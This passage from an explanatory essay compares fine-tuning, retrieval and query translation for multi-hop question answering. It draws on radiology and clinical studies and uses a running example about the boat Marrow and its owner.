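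The last column is weak evidence that the models could chain facts, although it seems to show that fine-tuning beats retrieval. GPT-4 and DeepSeek-R1 each wrote two questions about every short passage. The models trained on DeepSeek-R1's questions and were tested on GPT-4's, so a training question could already have supplied the answer or the connection that a test question needed. Training also gave the models a lot of practice with the format.

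The test also made retrieval easy. Each question came from a passage of about 200 tokens, so one successful search could find everything the model needed. No condition combined fine-tuning with retrieval.

A study of radiology questions does allow that comparison. Wind, Sopa and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-step retrieval and reasoning improves radiology question answering with large language models*, tested 25 models on 104 questions. Four of the models had extra clinical training. On average, these four scored 67% without retrieval, 67% with a single round of retrieval and 75% with a system that searched in several steps. Two of them, the MedGemma models, are clinical versions of general models in the same study:

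| Model | No retrieval | Single-step retrieval | Multi-step retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 46% | 53% | 62% |
| MedGemma 4B | 56% | 52% | 66% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 65% | 66% | 76% |
| MedGemma 27B | 71% | 75% | 81% |

For the larger pair of models, clinical training alone added 6 points, multi-step retrieval alone added 11, and the two together added 16. The corresponding gains for the smaller pair were 10, 16 and 20 points. The benefits overlapped only a little. However, each question is worth about a point, and none of the four models' individual gains from retrieval was statistically significant.

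The multi-step system looked up each answer option separately on Radiopaedia, a radiology reference site, and GPT-4o-mini then wrote a report on the evidence for and against each option. Some of the improvement may therefore come from the reasoning in that report rather than the search alone. On a second set of 65 questions, the gain for the clinically trained models was not statistically significant. The system took 324 seconds per question on average, compared with 54 without retrieval.

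### Searching for something without its name

The radiology questions came with answer options, which gave the system terms to search for. A question about where the Marrow's owner lives has no such options. A search for "Marrow" and "owner" should find the page about the boat, but the page about the owner, Ines Tarn, may contain neither word. Her page resembles the question only in saying where somebody lives, and every other resident's page does that too. The program can't search for her page by name until it has identified her as the owner.

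*Optimizing Question Semantic Space for Dynamic Retrieval-Augmented Multi-hop Question Answering* (2025) notes that earlier retrieval methods struggle with multi-hop questions. One response is IRCoT, which Trivedi and colleagues introduced in 2023 and which alternates between searching and reasoning. For the Marrow, it would work like this:

1. Search with the original question and find the boat's page.
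2. Write "The Marrow's owner is Ines Tarn."
3. Search with that sentence and find her page.
4. Write "Ines Tarn lives in Port Sele" and give the answer.

Each search depends on the one before. If each finds the right page 90% of the time, both succeed 81% of the time, and a wrong name in step 2 means the next search is for the wrong person. A model fine-tuned on the register might be able to skip the first search by recalling the owner's name. This would be a sensible way to combine the two methods, since the model would only have to recall a single fact in the direction it was trained on.

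### When the right text is there

Retrieving the right text doesn't guarantee a correct answer. A radiologist judged that the multi-step system had retrieved relevant material for 48 of the 104 questions. With this material, the 25 models still averaged only 81% on those questions. Models make similar mistakes even when the prompt contains every rule they need.

In some tasks, the main difficulty is applying facts rather than having them. In *Evaluation of DeepSeek with a RAG-based knowledge base in preoperative assessment*, Wu, Hou and colleagues (2026) had models assess 292 patients due for joint replacement. One task used a standard index of cardiac risk, which gives a point for each of six factors, such as heart failure or insulin-dependent diabetes. DeepSeek's chat model got the score and the risk category based on it right in 56.5% to 66.0% of cases. The version that reasons before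 answering was right in about 79%. Retrieving passages from 21 medical guidelines made no significant difference to either model. The index is widely used, so both models had probably learned it already, and the difficulty lay in checking its conditions against a patient's record.

An older experiment separates the two sources of error more cleanly. Zhang (2024), in *Large Language Models Still Face Challenges in Multi-Hop Reasoning with External Knowledge*, tested a version of GPT-3.5 on 100 two-hop questions and let it reason in writing. It answered 40% correctly with no supporting text, 83% with exactly the passages it needed, and 73% when four fifths of the supplied text was irrelevant. Current models would do better, but the 17% of questions it got wrong with exactly the passages it needed reflect errors in reading or reasoning, or faults in the questions.

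Zhang also changed the supplied text so that it contradicted what the model had learned. On a set of science questions, accuracy fell from 97% to 75%, and in 20% of cases the model gave the answer that was correct before the change. A company could have the same problem if it fine-tunes a model on this year's register and then retrieves text from next year's. If Ines Tarn has moved, the model may read her new address and still answer "Port Sele", where she used to live.

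### Leaving the inference to a query or a program

If the facts are in a database, the model can translate the question into a query, such as the join shown earlier for the Marrow's owner, and leave the database engine to combine the facts. The engine follows six links as reliably as two. In 2023 Qing Lyu and colleagues proposed a general version of this method, in which a language model writes the reasoning in a formal notation and a solver works out the answer.

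The remaining risk is in the translation. Asked where the Marrow's owner lives, a model might write:

```sql
SELECT town FROM lives WHERE person = 'Marrow';
```

This query searches for a person called Marrow without first looking up the owner. It returns nothing, so the mistake is easy to notice. A misunderstood question is more dangerous because the engine won't flag the mistake. For example, the model may fall into Codd's connection trap and query the owner's town when someone has asked about the boat's berth.

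The same risk arises when a program applies rules, such as the lamp bylaws. The model would fill in a short record stating the vessel, the time and whether the vessel is moored. If the model leaves out the mooring, the program will apply the bylaws correctly but to the wrong case.

In Dahl and Martínez's test of legal citations, described earlier, having a program apply the rules removed a little over half of the models' failures. Most of the remaining failures were translation errors, in which a model misread a source's description or put its details in the wrong fields.

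Long records make such errors more likely. If a model fills in each of ten fields correctly 97% of the time, and the errors are independent, the whole record is right only 74% of the time. The lamp rules need only three fields, which would all be right 91% of the time at the same rate. A clerk can also check three fields quickly, which is much easier than finding a mistake in a hidden state.
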